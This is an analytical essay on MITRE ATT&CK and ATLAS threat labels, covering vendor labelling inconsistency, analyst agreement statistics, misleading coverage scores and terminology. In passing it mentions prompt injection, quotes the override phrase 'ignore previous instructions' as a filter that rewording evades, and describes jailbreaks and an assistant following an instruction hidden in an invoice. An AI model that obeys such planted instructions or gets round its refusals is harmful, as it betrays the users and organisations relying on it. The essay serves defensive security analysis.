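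Virkud and colleagues found several cases in which security products file similar rules under different tactics. Elastic and Splunk both have a rule that fires when someone runs nslookup.exe, a Windows program for looking up internet addresses, with certain options. The rules differ by one option, but Elastic files its rule under Command and Control, and Splunk files its own under Exfiltration. An analyst using Elastic would conclude that the intruder was controlling the computer remotely, while an analyst using Splunk would conclude that the intruder was stealing data. Virkud and colleagues consider both labels reasonable because MITRE's descriptions are general enough to allow either.

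One command associated with Meterpreter, a tool for controlling a hacked computer, sets off rules in all three products. Carbon Black and Elastic label it Access Token Manipulation, because the attacker takes over another user's permissions. Splunk labels it Command and Scripting Interpreter, because the attacker does this by running a command, and adds a third technique. Carbon Black is also inconsistent within its own rules. It has two overlapping rules for the NotPetya malware, and only the broader one carries the label for stealing credentials.

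These pairs are stronger evidence than the 12.5%. They show that competent vendors can label the same action differently, but Virkud and colleagues don't count how often this happens among rules that detect the same thing.

When Virkud and colleagues took their results to MITRE, one staff member argued that the inconsistency might not be a problem and that the diversity could even be positive. The researchers agree that it is unlikely to trouble experienced professionals who use the labels to understand an alert. That seems right for someone reading one alert with the rule's description in front of him. But the bank's analyst searches old incidents by label, and if he searches for Exfiltration, he will miss everything the Elastic rule caught.

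### How often people agree

Researchers usually measure agreement between two people with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means only as much agreement as chance would produce.

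In *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), two security researchers judged whether 147 ATT&CK labels were correct. Their agreement was respectable, with a kappa of 0.67 when weighted to give credit for near misses. But they were checking labels someone else had proposed, which is easier than picking one from a list of over two hundred.

People struggle to pick the right technique, at least when they are new to ATT&CK. Savchenko (2025), in *How Hard Is It to Speak ATT&CK?*, reports preliminary results from exercises with 44 computer science students. From the traces an attack had left, the students recognised about 80% of what the attacker had done, but they misclassified about two thirds when matching the actions to ATT&CK techniques. They assigned eight different techniques to one command, which lists the network drives connected to a computer. All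 eight are in ATT&CK's Discovery column, so the students could agree on the attacker's goal and still disagree on the technique.

Students aren't professionals, and FAU, the same German university, is now inviting practitioners to do similar tasks in its *Study survey*. Context should help them. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) cites work by MITRE and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense that found many techniques ambiguous in isolation. A detection rule often checks one event, but an analyst with the whole incident can see whether the odd address lookups came before or after someone collected the payroll files.

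No published study appears to have measured how consistently analysts apply ATLAS. The closest is *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents that uses its own classes. Two coders first worked independently, and for the attacks that both recorded and fully classified, they chose the same main class 78.62% of the time (kappa 0.75, which implies about 15% agreement by chance).

The kappa of 0.75 measures agreement only on attacks that both coders recorded. One coder recorded 280 attacks and the other 251, but only 164 of the 367 distinct records appeared on both lists. The coders gave the same class to about 125 of those 164, or 34% of all distinct records. Some of the mismatch arises because one coder records two attacks where the other records one. Brodt and colleagues' stage counts have the same problem, since their framework has no firm rules for where one stage ends.

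An agreement study for ATLAS would therefore need to measure whether analysts break an incident into the same actions and whether they then give those actions the same labels. There is little reason to expect more agreement than for ATT&CK. In 2022, seven years after MITRE published ATT&CK, vendors were still labelling the same command differently, and ATLAS is younger and changes every month. MITRE's own records conflict on whether instructions in a file or an email count as direct or indirect injection.

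ATLAS has fewer techniques than ATT&CK, and an entry as broad as LLM Prompt Injection is easy to recognize, so analysts would probably agree on it most of the time. But colleagues learn less from a broader label. MITRE could make the narrower entries more useful by publishing rulings on awkward cases, for example that a suspicious file an analyst gives to a model always counts as indirect prompt injection. Virkud and colleagues suggest more extensive guidelines of this kind for ATT&CK.

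### Counting covered techniques

People who buy security products may be tempted to compare them by counting the techniques in the matrix that each one covers. A product "covers" a technique if it has at least one rule for it, so a product that covers 90 out of 100 techniques seems to score 90%. A company that assesses cyber risk told Virkud and colleagues that its customers often read such a figure as "90% secure". At least 19 security vendors have used ATT&CK in their advertising.

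Strom and colleagues say that ATT&CK isn't a checklist, and MITRE's guidance tells users not to shout "Bingo" when they have covered a technique. One reason is that a technique can have many procedures. For example, a rule that watches for ipconfig.exe would miss an intruder who gets the same network details from a PowerShell command. Both procedures belong to one technique, so a team with only that rule could still mark the technique as covered.

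This problem is worse for attacks on language models. A filter that blocks the phrase "ignore previous instructions" would count as coverage of prompt injection, even though an attacker can evade it just by rewording the instruction.

Good and poor rules also count equally toward coverage. Splunk and Elastic give each rule a risk score based on how likely an alert is to be a real attack and how much damage the attack could do. When Virkud and colleagues kept only the rules with high scores, Splunk's coverage fell from 52% to 25% and Elastic's from 48% to 26%. Carbon Black has no risk score, so they filtered its rules by severity instead, and its coverage fell only from 55% to 46%. A Splunk or Elastic customer whose analysts have time only for high-risk alerts gets about half the advertised coverage.

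Vendors also should not aim to cover every technique in the matrix. Fifty-three techniques had no rule in any of the three commercial products, and Virkud and colleagues found the reason for all but two. For 21 of them, the available detection methods are ineffective, often because they would raise too many false alarms. Another 13 target systems other than the computers these products monitor. Eight happen on systems the company doesn't control, as when an intruder studies its social media. A vendor could improve its score by writing bad rules for all of these. ATLAS has many similar techniques, since an attacker can train a stand-in model or craft a deceptive image entirely on his own computer.

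A coverage percentage also gives every technique the same weight. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* compared reports from 22 industry sources and found that 36% of the techniques appeared in none of them. A team that covered all the reported techniques and no others would score 64%. Attackers may use some of the unreported techniques undetected, but few security managers would knowingly spend as much on them as on phishing.

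Virkud and colleagues blame the industry more than MITRE for this, and they are mostly right, but MITRE deserves some blame too. In the same paper that warns against checklists, Strom and colleagues suggest that buyers compare the coverage of similar products before purchase, and buyers who follow that advice will want a number for coverage.

The labels are more useful individually than as an overall coverage score. If a bank's assistant reads email from strangers and the bank has no defense listed against indirect prompt injection, an overall score of 85% would hide that gap. Once the bank sees the gap, it can run attacks against its own assistant to find out how much protection it needs.

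It is still unclear whether teams that use the labels make better decisions. Virkud and colleagues studied rules rather than breaches. A fairly simple experiment would help. Researchers could give two groups of analysts the same incidents, with ATLAS labels for only one group, and compare what the groups decide to do. The agreement studies compare labels with other labels, so they don't test this.

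### What labels let researchers compare

Researchers can also use a shared vocabulary to look for patterns across many attacks. Tidjon and Khomh (2022) made an early attempt at this with ATLAS in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*. They collected 89 attack scenarios: 15 from ATLAS, 60 from the AI Incident Database (a public collection of press reports about harm involving AI) and 14 from research papers. They then labelled the scenarios with tactics and techniques and looked for patterns.

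Tidjon and Khomh could label far fewer than 89 scenarios. Only 13 of the 60 reports from the AI Incident Database contained anything that matched an ATLAS or ATT&CK entry, and removing duplicate reports of the same event left eight. The comparison rests on 37 labelled scenarios in total. The column now called AI Attack Staging appears in 30 of them, Impact in 21 and Resource Development in 15. Tidjon and Khomh present the 30 as a count across all 89 scenarios, or about a third, but it is 81% of the labelled ones.

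The other 47 reports, which got no labels, are only weak evidence against ATLAS, because Tidjon and Khomh had searched the database for the word "attack", which also turns up stories about attacks on people. Even some of the eight labeled reports are doubtful. One covers the theft of $50 million from the DAO, a cryptocurrency fund, in which the thief exploited a flaw in an ordinary program rather than a learned model. Another covers Tek Fog, an app for manipulating public opinion in India. Tidjon and Khomh labeled it as using a pre-trained model because it might have used one to write its messages.

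With those reservations, the labels show that preparation is the most common element and that 17 of the attackers had no inside knowledge of the target model. This supports what the Cylance case suggested, that attackers do much of their work where the victim can't see it. Without common labels, someone would have had to reread every report to discover this.

Tidjon and Khomh also looked for common sequences of tactics. Eight of the 14 research papers follow a sequence from staging to Defense Evasion to Impact. The last two labels are misleading because, in all eight papers, the technique under both is Evade ML Model. The attacker fooled the model once, but this single act is listed under two purposes and so appears in the analysis as two consecutive steps.

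Comparing attacks over time is also difficult because the records change. Tidjon and Khomh list five stages for the Cylance bypass, while MITRE's current record has six steps, including a Discovery step that theirs lacks. To find out whether attacks have grown longer since 2022, an analyst would first have to relabel the old cases using the current edition of the matrix. Otherwise, the analyst might be measuring changes in how MITRE records attacks.

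### Familiar words with unfamiliar meanings

Critics of the shared vocabulary also object that readers bring expectations to familiar words. The word "tactic" is an example. In *Just what are "tactics"?* (Bejtlich, 2020), Richard Bejtlich, a security writer who trained at a military academy, complains that MITRE uses it to mean goals. Soldiers use it for the way a commander arranges and employs forces to reach a goal. Tactics are also methods in business and ice hockey. He suspects that MITRE wanted to keep the military phrase "tactics, techniques, and procedures", and he notes that "GTP", with "goals" in place of "tactics", wouldn't have caught on.

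Bejtlich calls this a minor point that matters little to ATT&CK's content, but he raises it because MITRE promises a common language. A reader's reply, which he added to the post, supports his point. The reader agreed with him but called supply chain compromise a tactic used for initial access. In ATT&CK, initial access is the tactic and supply chain compromise is a technique, though confusing the two doesn't make anyone's network less safe.

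Other borrowed words can do more damage than an odd word for "goal", because they imply a remedy or a degree of harm. David C complains that "injection" leads developers to expect a fix like the one for SQL injection, and someone who believes such a fix exists may connect an assistant to confidential files. "Privilege Escalation" suggests that a jailbroken chatbot has gained access to something, when often it has only produced rude text.

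However, an analyst who knows ATT&CK already recognises 14 of the 16 columns in ATLAS. A replacement would require new training, new fields in every product that stores labels, and a decision about what to do with the old records. Vendors would also have to learn to apply the new terms consistently with one another, which they still don't do well with the existing terms after years of practice. Tolerating a misleading term or correcting its definition is usually easier than replacing the scheme.

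MITRE can also revise its terms while keeping the overall scheme, as it did when it split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion column into Stealth and Defense Impairment. If it makes the same change in ATLAS, it will have to decide where jailbreaks go, since a user who talks a chatbot out of a refusal is neither hiding from anyone nor disabling security software in the usual sense. A separate name for overcoming a model's refusal would give analysts one new term to learn.

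Familiar terms mainly help security staff. Engineers who train models may never have opened ATT&CK, and have to learn what Lateral Movement means before they can use the term. Microsoft seems to have understood this in 2020, when it offered the matrix to analysts but pointed engineers and policymakers to a separate list of the ways machine learning fails, and developers to separate guidance on planning for threats. At the bank, the testers and the analyst could use ATLAS terms with each other from the first day, but the engineers who run the assistant would also need to be told plainly that it had followed an instruction in an invoice.
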